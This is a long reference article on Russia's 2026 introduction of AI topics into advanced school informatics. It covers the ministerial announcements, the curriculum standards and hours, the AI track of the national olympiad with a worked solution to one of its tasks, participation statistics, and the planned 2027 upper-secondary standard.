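# Artificial intelligence in Russia's advanced school informatics courses

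## What the minister announced in May 2026

Around 20 May 2026, Russia's education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, announced that advanced informatics courses in schools would include artificial intelligence (AI) from 1 September. His ministry is responsible for schools, while a separate ministry oversees universities. Informatics covers computer science, programming and digital skills. Schools teach it at a basic level and at an advanced level, which takes more lesson time each week and suits pupils heading for technical degrees.

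According to www1.ru's *Neural Networks in Textbooks*, one of the fuller accounts of the announcement, Kravtsov traced the plan to the All-Russian School Olympiad, the state's yearly contest in school subjects, which runs from individual schools up to a national final. He described the informatics olympiad's AI track as one of the most relevant and most in demand, though the article gives no entry figures. The ministry now meant to bring the track into the curriculum.

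Kalak's short item on a Moldovan business site, *In Russia, artificial intelligence training will be introduced into the school curriculum*, credited the Russian news group RBC with the story. Neither account includes the place or occasion of the minister's remarks. According to the Talent and Success Foundation's *ICT* (2026), the olympiad's AI track held its invitational round that same week, on 19 and 20 May, though this may be a coincidence.

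Kravtsov promised that pupils would learn the principles of neural networks, which are models made of many simple units whose numerical weights a computer adjusts during training. They would also learn to assess the answers that AI systems give and to spot mistakes in them. According to www1.ru, the aim of teaching both is for children to understand the limits of these tools and verify the results as well as use them. Assessing answers is the more unusual topic for an informatics class. Pupils can learn to build a small neural network without learning when to distrust a chatbot, and checking its answers can take knowledge of other subjects, such as history.

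The plan covered only advanced informatics, though the ministry might later extend it to more pupils. Kravtsov's ministry had already approved AI textbooks for the middle grades as a step in that direction. Neither account gives a list of topics or a number of lessons, or cites an order amending the curriculum. The announcement circulated again on 30 July in much the same form. *Школьники с 1 сентября начнут изучать профиль «Искусственный интеллект»* (2026), an item from the regional news agency РИА «Дагестан», reported that pupils would "begin" to study AI in advanced informatics lessons from September.

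### Grades, levels and hours

Russian general schooling lasts eleven years. Grades 1 to 4 are primary school and grades 5 to 9 are lower secondary school, after which pupils can leave for a vocational college. Those who stay on enter upper secondary school, grades 10 and 11, usually at about 16. They finish with the Unified State Exam, whose scores universities use for admission. Pupils take some subjects at the advanced level and the rest at the basic level mainly in these last two years, although some schools offer advanced informatics earlier.

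In grades 10 and 11, informatics gets one hour a week at the basic level and four at the advanced level, according to *Обновление учебного предмета «Информатика» на базовом и углубленном уровне изучения* (Самылкина, Костенко and Волынчук, 2026), a journal article by three education specialists in Moscow on the revision of the upper-secondary requirements for informatics. The article recommends that schools favour advanced study in lower secondary school too, at two hours a week. An "hour" here means a lesson, and a Russian school year has about 34 teaching weeks, so over the two final years a basic-level pupil has roughly 68 informatics lessons and an advanced pupil roughly 272.

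Those hours determine what a teacher can attempt. At the basic level, Самылкина and colleagues explain, pupils acquire a general idea of the concepts, reproduce a few standard algorithms and get some practice with software. Advanced pupils should cover more material, work fluently with concepts, algorithms and methods, and apply what they have learned reliably. The revisers kept the Hamming code, a way of detecting and correcting errors in transmitted data, only at the advanced level, because one hour a week left no time to practise it at the basic level. They also split the requirements on databases between the levels, since one hour a week is not enough to train a competent database user. A serious treatment of neural networks would also need more time than that, so the advanced level is the obvious place for it.

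The announcement concerned only advanced informatics, so it was narrower than many of the headlines suggested. Advanced informatics attracts pupils who are preparing for university courses in information technology. Neither the coverage of the May announcement nor that of the ministry's later statement in August includes a count of pupils or schools, and no figure has turned up elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether the plan concerned a large or small share of upper secondary pupils. Pupils whose schools offer informatics only at the basic level would presumably have gained nothing from it.

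### The documents that bind a school

The ministry changes what happens in classrooms mostly through three documents that it issues, since a minister's announcement alone does not change teaching.

The federal standard is an order listing what pupils must know and be able to do by the end of each stage of school. A typical entry requires basic-level pupils to understand the possibilities and limitations of AI technologies in various fields, but leaves open how to teach this. The federal programme adds detail by turning the standard into topics and hours for each subject. Under Russia's education law, each school writes its own teaching programme, but the content and expected results may not fall below the federal ones, so a school can teach more about AI than the federal programme requires, but not less.

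The approved AI textbooks were the most concrete part of the May announcement. The AI Alliance (2026), an association of Russian companies that co-produced the books, had announced in February that the ministry's Order No. 973 put them on the federal textbook list for use from September 2026. Schools can order the ministry-approved textbooks on this list, but listing a book does not add lessons that use it to the timetable. The AI textbooks are for grades 5 to 9, while most of the advanced informatics pupils Kravtsov was talking about are in grades 10 and 11.

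New compulsory content in advanced informatics would thus have to appear in the standard or in the federal programme. But AI was already there. The advanced level, as Самылкина and colleagues describe it, presupposes some acquaintance with information security, data analysis, machine learning (methods by which a program derives its rules from examples) and AI. They submitted their article in January 2026, four months before Kravtsov spoke, and the advanced programme they refer to dates from 2023. They argued that these topics did not go far enough. They wanted pupils to have basic programming skills and, building on these, to become confident users of AI services for search, text generation, analysis and writing code.

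The ministry funded the three researchers' work, and their article describes how expert groups rewrote the standard, so they had good reason to present the rewriting as necessary. If anything, that makes their description of the old requirements more credible on this point, because people arguing for more AI in the curriculum had little to gain from pointing out that some was already there. The article also shows that the revision was well under way before May, since they were citing the ministry's draft of a new upper-secondary standard in early January.

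### What "profile" means

Kravtsov spoke of an AI *profil'*, which English versions translate as "profile". The word has at least two meanings in Russian schools, which causes much of the confusion about the announcement.

In the olympiad, "profile" means a track. One school's notice to its staff, *Об изменениях в проведении олимпиады по информатике* (mbou-sosh6.gosuslugi.ru), lists four profiles in the informatics contest: programming, artificial intelligence, robotics and information security. Pupils may enter only one, and the school asks teachers to make this clear at sign-up. It adds that not every school can prepare pupils for all four, and that some of the able children the olympiad is meant to find may be studying a field on their own. Яковлева (2026) uses the word in the same sense in *Московский школьник победил на Международной олимпиаде по ИИ в Казахстане*, reporting that Alexander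 Povarov, a Moscow school-leaver who won gold at the international AI olympiad, had also come first in the AI profile of the national one.

In grades 10 and 11, "profile" also means the specialisation of a class. A school may open a technological or humanities profile, for example, each with its own set of existing subjects taught at the advanced level. A pupil in a technological class might take advanced mathematics and advanced informatics. A profile in either sense is not a new subject with its own timetable slot, marks and teacher.

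Two reports could easily give readers a different impression. www1.ru called the AI profile a "new specialization" that would join the advanced curriculum, which sounds like a new type of class. Kalak called it a "new training profile" and then a "new course", open to pupils who study informatics at the advanced level and take part in olympiads. www1.ru doesn't mention the olympiad condition, which would have made far fewer pupils eligible. Kalak probably confused where the idea came from with whom it was for.

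Given how Russian schooling is structured, the ministry probably wanted to add topics from the olympiad's AI track to an existing subject. The journalists are not wholly to blame for the confusion, because moving a contest "profile" into the curriculum is an odd thing to promise. Someone would have to turn the contest's problems and rounds into topics and teaching hours, and in May no one had said who would do that or by when.

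### The August statement

On 6 August 2026, less than four weeks before the start of term, the ministry described its plans again with a different verb. It said pupils would "continue" to study AI systematically in informatics lessons during the 2026/27 school year, according to *Кравцов* (2026) in parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. They would learn the basic concepts, what AI and machine learning are, and where people use them. Advanced pupils would also study typical data-analysis tasks and the working principles, capabilities and limitations of AI technologies.

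Little on this list is new. Data analysis, machine learning and AI were already part of the advanced level before May, and even the basic level included an understanding of what AI can and cannot do. The statement reads much more like a description of the existing curriculum than the launch of a new one. *От нейросетей до собственных систем* (2026), from the news site Life.ru, contains both descriptions. It opens by saying that pupils will continue to study AI in informatics, and closes by recalling an earlier story that said they would start.

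Kravtsov also addressed worries that pupils would let machines do their schoolwork and that AI would crowd out ordinary teaching. He warned that a pupil who hands every exercise to a neural network does not gain real knowledge, and said that passing the state exams still required independent work. Парламентская газета reported that he ruled out replacing traditional instruction or introducing compulsory AI lessons. According to Life.ru, he ruled out a separate compulsory *subject*.

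In early August, a promise not to create an AI subject meant nearly the same as a promise of no compulsory AI lessons. The difference became important on 21 August, when the ministry announced a separate AI course for all schools, outside the ordinary subject lessons, as Рассейкина (2026) reported in *Российских школьников начнут учить искусственному интеллекту*. By November, the planned start had moved to September 2027, according to Ведомости's *Кравцов объявил о введении курса по ИИ в школах* (2026). The course is not formally a subject, so it is compatible with the first promise but harder to reconcile with the second.

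The larger change in the August statement was due to take effect on 1 September 2027, when a new standard would give upper secondary pupils more practical work. Life.ru listed creating and training neural networks, the foundations of machine learning, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology would also become more applied, and the standard would add skill in working with AI to the results it expects across all subjects. Every pupil in grades 10 and 11, not only those taking advanced informatics, is to learn to apply AI from that date, according to РИА Новости's *Все старшеклассники с 2027 года будут осваивать искусственный интеллект* (2026).

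The ministry had scheduled the new standard for a date other than September 2026, and the textbooks that became available that month were for younger children. The AI track already existed, and the advanced programme had included some AI since 2023. Kravtsov had nonetheless announced a 1 September start in May, and regional media were still repeating it at the end of July. This leaves open what tenth-graders in advanced informatics classes would encounter that September that tenth-graders a year earlier had not.

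## The AI track of the national informatics olympiad

The AI track had existed for a single season when Kravtsov described it as one of the most in demand. The olympiad as a whole covers 24 subjects and attracts more than 6.5 million pupils a year, according to the official report on the contest in Sverdlovsk region, in the Urals (Антонова and Зимина, 2026, *Итоги проведения всероссийской олимпиады школьников в Свердловской области в 2025/2026 учебном году*). Until 2025 informatics was a single contest, and in practice mostly a programming competition. The Talent and Success Foundation's *Informatics* (2025) describes the invitational round of 29 and 30 May 2025, held before the new school year, as a single contest. Every task for the oldest group required pupils to write a program.

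### From one contest to four

Four tracks replaced the single contest in the 2025/26 school year. The programming track is the old informatics olympiad under a new name, according to the school notice to teachers that lists the tracks. The robotics track moved from technology, a separate school subject. The information security track begins with a test on data protection, cryptography and network security, and the next stage adds a project and practical work on a virtual machine. The AI track has three kinds of task: mathematics; data analysis and machine learning in Python; and ordinary programming in a language such as Python, C++ or Java.

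The order that created the four informatics tracks is harder to identify. The federal documents that Антонова and Зимина list include the ministry's general rules for the olympiad, Order No. 678 of November 2020, and a letter of 11 September 2025, No. 03-1763, on how pupils take part in subjects that have tracks. They list no order creating the informatics tracks, and none has turned up elsewhere. The ministry signed the letter on the day Sverdlovsk's school round began, and the technical requirements for informatics appeared less than a week before the informatics contest. Schools had almost no time to prepare pupils for a kind of task that most of their teachers had never set.

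Sources also conflict on whether a pupil may enter more than one track. The school notice limits pupils to one and attributes the rule to an instruction from the ministry. But the guide that Всероссийская олимпиада школьников (2025) issued for the October school round in Moscow Region, the territory around the capital, allowed pupils to enter several, and suggested robotics on Monday, AI on Wednesday and programming on Thursday. Perhaps the ministry meant the limit to apply only from the second stage, though neither document makes that distinction. The discrepancy affects counts of entrants, because three entries could come from one pupil in a region that allows several tracks but would come from three pupils in a region that allows only one.

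### From the school round to the final

Entrants must pass four stages. The dates below apply to all subjects. The dates for the first two stages are for the Sverdlovsk region, and other regions set their own.

| Stage | Dates, 2025/26 | Who writes the informatics tasks | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 11 September to 24 October | Talent and Success Foundation | Online |
| Municipal | 6 November to 11 December | Regional commission of teachers and academics | In person |
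| Regional | 12 January to 28 February | Central commission | In person |
| Final | 14 March to 4 May | Central commission | In person, in regions the ministry chooses |

The school round in informatics is open to grades 5 to 11. In Moscow Region, pupils taking the AI track could start at any time between 9:00 and 20:00 on 13, 14 or 15 October. They had 90 minutes in grades 5 and 6, 180 minutes in grades 7 and 8, and 235 minutes in grades 9 to 11. These limits applied to every track. Raw scores from different tracks cannot be compared because the tracks are marked on different scales. Инженерный лицей НГТУ's *Итоговые результаты участников школьного этапа всероссийской олимпиады школьников в 2025-2026 учебном году*, the results sheet of a Novosibirsk school, lists a maximum of 112 points for AI in grades 9 to 11, against 500 for programming, 65 for robotics and 25 for information security.

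The problems for younger children require no knowledge of machine learning. In a puzzle for grades 4 and 5, from the olympiad's *Разбор заданий пригласительного этапа ВсОШ по информатике* (2026), three AI models answer 40 yes-or-no questions and a fourth copies the majority. All four models agree on "no" for 10 questions and on "yes" for 12, and the fourth answers "yes" 15 times in total. Pupils have to find how many questions got exactly one "no". The answer is three, because 12 of the fourth model's 15 "yes" answers are unanimous, and one model must disagree on each of the rest. The first question in Всероссийская олимпиада школьников's *Задания пригласительного этапа ВсОШ по информатике (профиль «Искусственный интеллект») для 6-7 классов* (2026) is a word problem about how many of 100 pupils chose each olympiad track.

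The Talent and Success Foundation says that entrants in the invitational AI round need a computer with a spreadsheet program and a programming environment from grade 6 upwards. Matrices appear by the municipal stage, where Sverdlovsk's AI paper for grades 9 to 11 opens with small tables of numbers to multiply and a three-by-three convolution filter, which image-recognition programs use to pick out features. The paper explains the rule for multiplying matrices, presumably because many entrants would not have learned it.

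The region's equipment list for the AI track also requires only a dual-core 1.5 GHz processor and four gigabytes of memory, which almost any school computer can match. Such a machine couldn't train a large neural network in an afternoon, so the tasks have to be small.

Pupils may not use AI to solve the problems. At the municipal stage, the only websites they can open are the marking system and an online compiler for running their code. Sverdlovsk's informatics commission still checked all the programming and AI entries afterwards for copying and machine-written code. In the AI track, it used a Yandex service that measures how similar programs are, then rechecked every entry with 400 points or more and pupils who had submitted many attempts without scoring. The commission disqualified 12 entrants in the AI track and 25 in programming. Its method relies on the fact that chatbots tend to give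 different people nearly identical solutions, so it would probably miss a pupil who rewrote the output with some care.

Each region sets the pass mark for the third stage, and the ministry sets the one for the final. Winners and runners-up from the previous year qualify automatically if they are still at school. A region where nobody reaches the ministry's mark in a subject may send its best scorer.

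### One task, step by step

The AI track begins to resemble a test of machine learning at the third stage. The central commission wrote one paper for the whole country, and the first round, held on 17 January 2026, has been published (Всероссийская олимпиада школьников, 2026). It has eight tasks worth 50 points each. Seven ask for a typed answer, and pupils have up to ten attempts at each but find out only afterwards whether their last one was right. The eighth requires a program.

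Several of the seven tasks are mathematics problems with an AI theme, and one is a number puzzle unrelated to AI. The second task is better. In it, Vasya has built a neural network that turns the two coordinates of a point into the three numbers of a colour, but he forgot to include the added constants and the non-linear functions that normally sit between its layers. The pupil is given the colours at (−2, 3) and (1, 3) and has to find the colour at (−7, 6).

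The layer sizes, 256, 128 and 64, are a distraction. Without the missing parts, each layer only multiplies by a matrix, and a chain of such multiplications amounts to a single one. The network therefore respects sums and multiples. Since (−7, 6) equals three times (−2, 3) minus (1, 3), the output is three times the first colour minus the second:

3 × (60, 40, 100) − (200, 50, 80) = (−20, 70, 220)

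Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the program replaces −20 with 0, and the answer is 0, 70, 220. A pupil who works this out has understood why real networks need non-linear functions, since without them several layers can do no more than one.

In the programming task, "The lonely circle", the program receives up to 100,000 points on a plane, each labelled −1 or +1. At least one circle has all the −1 points strictly inside it and all the +1 points strictly outside. The program must print the centre and radius of any such circle within ten seconds, using no more than 64 megabytes of memory. Each test passed earns one point, up to 50. Pupils have 100 attempts and can see their score as they go.

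The paper also supplies a short program that trains a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight line. The program cannot solve the problem without changes, because the sample data has +1 points at (4, 0) and (−4, 0) and a −1 point halfway between them, so no straight line can separate the classes.

A simple method, which would score only on the easier tests, is to centre the circle on the average position of the −1 points and choose a radius that reaches all of them but not the nearest +1 point. This works on the sample data, where the average is (0.2, 0.6), the farthest −1 point is about 2.3 away and the nearest +1 point about 3.4, so a radius of 2.8 separates them. The method can fail when most of the −1 points are bunched together. If nine of them lie close to (2, 0), one is at (−2, 0) and a +1 point is at (4, 0), the average falls near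 (1.6, 0). That is about 3.6 from the lone −1 point but only 2.4 from the +1 point, so no circle with that centre can include the first and exclude the second.

A better solution starts from the equation of the circle. A point (x, y) is inside a circle with centre (a, b) and radius R if

(x − a)² + (y − b)² < R²

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives

x² + y² − 2ax − 2by + c < 0, where c = a² + b² − R²

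For any given point, x, y and x² + y² are known numbers, and the unknowns a, b and c appear only in the first power. Each −1 point therefore gives a linear inequality, and each +1 point gives one in the opposite direction. In the sample, the circle with centre (0, 0) and radius 3 has c = −9. The point (2, 0) gives 4 − 9 = −5, so it is inside, and (4, 0) gives 16 − 9 = 7, so it is outside.

A pupil can use this by adding one column, x² + y², to the table in the supplied program and calculating the circle from the trained model's weights. Practitioners often add features in this way to make a curved boundary straight. This approach may still not earn full marks. Coordinates go up to a billion, so their squares run to 18 or 19 digits, more than ordinary floating-point numbers store exactly, and the data need rescaling first. The supplied method can also become very slow with 100,000 points.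 When a straight line happens to separate the classes, the model may return a circle with the wrong class inside. The safest approach is to treat the inequalities as a linear programming problem with three unknowns, which some algorithms can solve in average time proportional to the number of points.

So the task rewards a pupil who understands what the library does over one who can only call it. It doesn't test prediction, though, because the program is given every point it will be marked on, whereas a machine-learning model has to work on examples that weren't in its training data. The fourth task doesn't test prediction either. Pupils have to find the straight line with the smallest mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and actual values) on 14 points they already have. No task in the round involves checking a chatbot's answer, which was half of what Kravtsov promised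 for lessons.

### How popular the track was

Kravtsov's claim about demand is hard to test. No national count of entrants, finalists or winners by track has turned up, although one may exist. Alexander Povarov of Moscow won the AI final, but no full list of its finalists and their regions has turned up either. The best available figures are from Sverdlovsk, and they combine the four tracks.

| Informatics in Sverdlovsk region | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
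|---|---|---|---|
| School-round entrants | 18,743 | 22,494 | 32,079 |
| Regional-stage entrants | 212 | 208 | 266 |
| Municipalities represented at the regional stage | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| Pupils invited to the national final | 16 | 19 | 39 |

School-round entries in informatics rose by more than 42% in the first year of the tracks, the fastest growth among the six subjects the region runs on the same online platform. Антонова and Зимина credit the split into tracks. It probably helped, since entries across all subjects rose by only about 7%. But informatics entries had already grown by 20% the year before, when there were no tracks, and the figures don't show how much of the later rise is due to AI.

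Robotics brought its own entrants to informatics, so some of the apparent growth may be pupils who would previously have been counted under technology. At the regional stage in 2025/26, technology lost 47 entrants while informatics gained 58. The jump in invitations to the final is also partly because four contests have more places to fill than one.

There is better evidence that the new format suited more pupils. At Sverdlovsk's municipal stage, half of the informatics entries scored zero in 2024/25, and 12% did a year later. Антонова and Зимина suggest the split as a possible reason. A pupil who couldn't write a working program scored nothing in the old contest but might score on the AI track's mathematics and data questions. The drop may instead be due to easier tasks.

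Of the 38 Sverdlovsk pupils who competed in the four informatics finals, two won and 16 were runners-up. The only national breakdown by region combines all 24 subjects, so the AI track may be more or less evenly spread than these figures. Moscow had 3,788 places in the finals, Moscow Region 1,116, Tatarstan 563 and St Petersburg 519, while Sverdlovsk ranked sixth with 141. Moscow's share was between 41% and 45%, depending on whether the ministry counted entries or people.

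### Two other AI contests

Much larger numbers circulate for the All-Russian AI Olympiad, a separate competition with a very similar name, its own organisers and its own final. It has run since 2021, four years longer than the AI track. It is open to grades 8 to 11 and, since 2026, to students at vocational colleges, including foreigners. Its qualifying round has six tasks, according to *Школьники и студенты могут присоединиться к олимпиаде по ИИ до 6 октября* (2026), a report in the teachers' newspaper Учительская газета. The tasks include writing code, building a model that makes accurate predictions and answering ten analytical questions about a table of data. These tasks are closer to everyday machine learning than the January paper was.

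In 2026 more than 68,000 people applied. Учительская газета's *Космические задачи и 100 баллов ЕГЭ* (2026) reported that 3,540 went on to the main stage, including 2,947 school pupils and 593 college students. Ninth-graders were the largest group of school applicants, at almost 18,000. Not everyone who applied took part. At the opening of the final, Kravtsov said that over 67,000 people had registered and over 36,000 had taken part in the qualifying round, as Московская правда reported in *Стартовал финальный этап олимпиады по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). A day later, Ведомости reported in a headline that nearly 70,000 pupils were taking part, almost double Kravtsov's figure for participants.

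About 60 students reached the final in November. They worked on problems that four universities had prepared using data from Roscosmos, the state space corporation. Агентство «Москва» (2026), in *Двое школьников из Москвы стали призерами Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ*, reported the ministry's count of finalists from 18 Russian regions, including 14 from Moscow, six from St Petersburg, and five each from Moscow Region and Tatarstan. The three winners came from Penza region, St Petersburg and Ivanovo region. Moscow's share of the finalists was under a quarter, well below its share in the national olympiad's finals.

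These figures show that tens of thousands of teenagers will try an AI contest. They can't support what Kravtsov said in May about the AI track, because they come from a different competition with different rules, and the 2026 applications came in months after he spoke.

The third contest is the International Olympiad in AI, for national teams of school pupils. Kazakhstan hosted it from 2 to 7 August 2026. *Третий год подряд* (Аргументы и факты, 2026) reports that 465 pupils from 105 countries took part. Russia won seven gold medals and one bronze and finished first overall for the third year running, according to the AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026). *Школьная сборная России третий год подряд стала абсолютным чемпионом* (CNews, 2026) reports that China came second and Poland third, based on information from Central University, the private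 Moscow university that trains the Russian team.

Selection for that team involved another competition, the regional Northern Eurasia OAI. The AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026) reports that 164 candidates from 17 countries entered the preliminary rounds. Sixty pupils from 23 Russian cities then attended a training camp on the campus of Sber's corporate university. Over 140 hours they worked on 12 very hard problems, spent more than 30 hours in competition rounds and heard 13 lectures by specialists from companies and universities, including Sberbank, VK, T-Bank and Moscow State University. On 12 May the organisers named the eight who would go to Kazakhstan. One of the gold medallists told Вести (2026), in *Российские школьники поделились впечатлениями от победы на олимпиаде по ИИ*, that leading universities then coached the team for two months.

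The medals are a fine result for those eight pupils and their coaches, but they are weak evidence about schools, since a country can win with a handful of exceptional teenagers whatever happens in other classes. A pupil with one informatics lesson a week would need more than four school years to match the hours of that one camp. The AI track and the plan for September 2026 also came too late to explain Russia's earlier results. Russia first won in 2024, before the AI track existed. At one earlier olympiad, against 61 countries, its pupils took six golds, a silver and a bronze in the individual event, according to HSE, a Moscow university whose students were among the medallists.

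### Who gains from olympiad preparation

If the ministry builds lessons on an olympiad, those lessons may serve the schools that already win olympiads. Sverdlovsk's results give this worry some support. Of the region's 141 entries in the 2026 finals, across all subjects, 123 came from Yekaterinburg, including 60 from a single school attached to Ural Federal University and 25 from Gymnasium No. 9. Антонова and Зимина write that most municipalities have no systematic preparation. At the regional stage, some pupils from remote districts leave before time is up because they would otherwise miss their transport home, and the teachers who bring them sometimes tell them to leave.

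Some strong pupils also move to schools in Moscow and Moscow Region. Sverdlovsk, like other regions with good olympiad training, loses finalists this way between the third stage and the final, and in 2026 five pupils who had qualified from Sverdlovsk competed for other regions. In May, the AI Alliance listed one member of the national AI team as being from Volgograd, and in November he won a prize at the All-Russian AI Olympiad as a pupil of a Moscow school. Such moves make the capital's schools look better at producing talent than they are, though the pupils may well get better teaching there.

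The school round is free, runs online in informatics and requires only an access code from the school. In Sverdlovsk, 77% of pupils in grades 4 to 11 tried at least one subject. Winners and runners-up in the final can enter university without exams. In *School Startup in Olympiad in Informatics*, Tsvetkova and Kiryukhin (2025) argue that the advanced course can also serve as free training, because since September 2023 pupils have been able to take it from grade 7 with state-provided textbooks. But they compare the course with the syllabus of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, so their argument applies better to the programming track than to the AI track. It also assumes that the pupil's school offers the advanced course.

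The AI contests also give some support to the defenders' case, because they have found pupils outside Moscow. The team chosen to compete in Kazakhstan in 2026 included pupils from Sochi and Izhevsk, two each from St Petersburg and Novosibirsk, and only one whom the AI Alliance listed under Moscow. The overall winner of the All-Russian AI Olympiad came from a lyceum in Penza region. These examples don't show how often the contests find such pupils, and lyceums are selective schools even outside the capital.

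The Sverdlovsk figures provide a broader but rougher test. Of the region's 73 municipalities, 70 had informatics entrants in the online school round and 60 in the municipal round, but only 17 had any at the regional stage, the same number as the year before, although 58 more pupils took part. Free online entry therefore reaches almost every municipality. In their first year, the four tracks increased the number of pupils who reached the regional stage, but mostly from places that had already been sending pupils.

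Experience mattered less than usual in the AI track's first season. Sverdlovsk ran 70 hours of classes for its programming finalists but none for its AI finalists, who could only consult members of the regional jury, because there were no past papers or teaching materials to work from. Official training offered little to anyone, but pupils who could turn to a parent, a private tutor or a university department would still have had an advantage, though one harder to see in the results. Past papers now exist, and schools that are good at drilling pupils on them will presumably start doing so.

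## What advanced pupils learn about AI

AI reached Russian informatics lessons long before the olympiad had an AI track. *Имплементация основ искусственного интеллекта в курс информатики среднего общего образования* (Каракозов, Самохвалова and Рыжова, 2024) describes a gradual build-up of AI content over the subject's nearly forty years in schools. Teaching materials used to stop at expert systems, programs that apply specialists' if-then rules. Newer materials also cover a wider range of AI problems and include practical work and research projects. Whether September 2026 brought anything new therefore depends on how much of this the advanced course already contained.

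### The course before September 2026

Informatics is compulsory in grades 7 to 9. In these grades, advanced pupils study the same topics in the same order as other pupils, according to *Методические рекомендации по изучению основ искусственного интеллекта* (Самылкина and Салахова, 2025), a teachers' guide from a state institute that works on school curricula. Advanced pupils also have a second weekly lesson for more exercises and practical work. The school takes this lesson from the part of the timetable it fills itself. The two levels differ much more in grades 10 and 11.

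| Informatics lessons | Basic level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 7 to 9 | 1 a week, about 102 in total | 2 a week, about 204 in total |
| Grades 10 and 11 | 1 a week, 68 in total | 4 a week, 272 in total |

Draft plans for a lyceum in Novosibirsk match the figures for the last two grades. The advanced plan, *Рабочая программа по информатике для 10 и 11 классов, углубленный уровень* (Муль, 2025), allows 136 lessons in each grade, and the basic plan, *Рабочая программа по информатике для 10 и 11 классов, базовый уровень* (Муль, 2025), allows 34.

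These totals cover the whole subject, and no count of AI lessons has been found for either stage. In grades 7 to 9 there may be no fixed number. Самылкина and Салахова write that the federal programmes include AI as a promising branch of information technology, but they attach it to existing course topics and let the teacher decide how far to go. Their suggestions for the advanced level follow.

| Part of the course | AI and data topics for advanced pupils in grades 7 to 9 |
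|---|---|
| Digital literacy | The difference between information, knowledge, data and big data; online communication services; the law on software with AI features |
| Theoretical foundations | How services process text, sound and images; classification and clustering; graphs, leading to decision trees; a neural network as an example of a mathematical model |
| Algorithms and programming | Handling text in Python; robotics with AI |
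| Information technologies | Writing prompts; translation and recognition services; chatbots; analysing and visualising data |

According to the guide, the one lesson a week at the basic level is already too full for AI to be a separate topic. A teacher can only touch on it, for example by asking how "data" differ from "big data", or by letting pupils generate a picture and explaining roughly how the program made it. Pupils who want more can do a project, take part in a quiz or go on an excursion.

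The guide's exercises give some idea of such lessons. A class studying the history of computers can hear that John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956, that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed the neural network in 1943, and that Frank Rosenblatt first built one in the late 1950s. Pupils use a search engine's AI mode to write up to two pages on Soviet computers, with sources. They also point a phone camera at their informatics textbook, search for it by image, and see how the angle and lighting affect the results.

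Another exercise is out of date. Pupils invent sentences like those of the American computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which only common sense shows whom a pronoun refers to. In the guide's example, a daughter persuades her mother to buy a computer "when she grows up", and the class asks a voice assistant who will grow up. The exercise is meant to support the guide's claim that no program can work out meaning from context. Current chatbots get most such sentences right, so a class that tries it may conclude the opposite.

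The curriculum institute published the current advanced programme for grades 10 and 11 in 2023. Самылкина and colleagues, whose article on the revised standard also covers the older requirements, write that the programme gives far more time than before to programming in professional languages. It also covers AI and data analysis, mostly as topics to understand. Pupils should know what machine learning is for, the typical problems of data analysis, and how AI systems work and where they fail. The basic and advanced levels already differed in depth, but neither required pupils to train a model.

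### What changed on 1 September 2026

According to one source, a list on a school's website (t-62.uralschool.ru, *основные изменения, которые вступают в силу с 1 сентября 2026 года*), upper-secondary pupils in the advanced course would begin to learn AI as a working tool from 1 September 2026. They would study generative algorithms, machine translation, and speech and image recognition, with an emphasis on using ready-made products well rather than programming neural networks from scratch.

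The list links to the ministry's Order No. 808 of 10 November 2025. About ten changes follow that single link, including a trial of marks for behaviour and a cut in foreign-language lessons in grades 5 to 7, and the school doesn't match any of them to a clause of the order. The list alone is not enough to conclude that Order No. 808 amended the advanced informatics programme.

On 19 August the federal education inspectorate, Рособрнадзор, described the same topics and the same emphasis on ready-made tools, as Вечерняя Казань (2026) reported in *В российских школах продолжат преподавать ИИ на уроках информатики*. But the inspectorate said pupils would *continue* to study these topics, rather than begin, and that teachers already had guidance on the subject. The two descriptions are so similar that they probably come from one official text, with "continue" changed to "begin", or the reverse,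 in a later version.

The compulsory AI content of advanced informatics seems to have changed little, if at all, on 1 September 2026. If Order No. 808 added anything, it was practice with existing AI services. The ministry signed that order in November 2025, before Kravtsov first announced his plan in May 2026, so his announcement did not cause it. The content he promised for September, the principles of neural networks and the limits of AI tools, is largely what the August statements described as continuing.

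No new guidance appears to have brought the olympiad's AI track into ordinary lessons on the minister's start date either. The 2025 guide already had an appendix on running an elective or extracurricular course to prepare pupils for AI olympiads, and Самылкина and colleagues recommend that schools use extracurricular time to prepare for all four informatics tracks. A school that followed this advice could have been coaching pupils for the AI track a year before that date, outside the lessons the minister was talking about.

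The ministry has issued recommendations on when teachers may let pupils use AI services, and it considers such use acceptable from grade 5 (Шафирко, 2026, *В России утвердили новый стандарт обучения для старших классов*). The recommendations cover the use of AI for schoolwork and add no topics to the informatics course.

### Who the 2027 standard applies to

The bigger revision takes effect on 1 September 2027, under a new federal standard for grades 10 and 11 that the ministry approved in mid-September 2026. Informatics is one of 16 subjects that the standard lists for study at the basic or advanced level, according to РИА Новости's *Минпросвещения утвердило обязательные школьные предметы для старших классов* (2026). Three of the 16 depend on a request from pupils or parents (a second foreign language and two subjects related to pupils' native languages), but informatics does not.

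The new standard will apply to grade 10 from September 2027 and to grade 11 a year later, although headlines have said that "all" pupils in both grades will learn AI from September 2027. The education ministry of Amur region, in the Russian Far East, said in *Старшеклассников Амурской области научат применять искусственный интеллект* (Ларина, 2026) that pupils now in those grades will finish under the old standard. Pupils in grade 10 in 2026/27 will therefore still follow the old requirements in grade 11, and the first pupils to leave school under the new standard will do so in 2029.

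Advanced study remains optional. A school can keep six profiles, each of which must include at least two advanced subjects. A school could form an IT class within the technological profile, as Митрофанов (2026) notes in *Старшая школа по-новому*. Pupils will also be able to take every subject at the basic level, which should let them enter grade 10 without extra selection. This is good for pupils whom selection would have kept out, but the new advanced requirements will not affect those who take informatics at the basic level.

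The number of lessons for each topic will depend on the federal programme, which the ministry is rewriting to match. *Рабочие программы среднего общего образования обновят в РФ к новому учебному году* (Агентство «Москва», 2026) describes a draft order that revises informatics at both levels, along with mathematics, physics and several other subjects. The order was still a draft in October. The ministry also plans to include sections on AI in a new state informatics textbook, according to *Школьники будут изучать искусственный интеллект в курсе информатики* (Петрова, 2026).

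### From understanding AI to building with it

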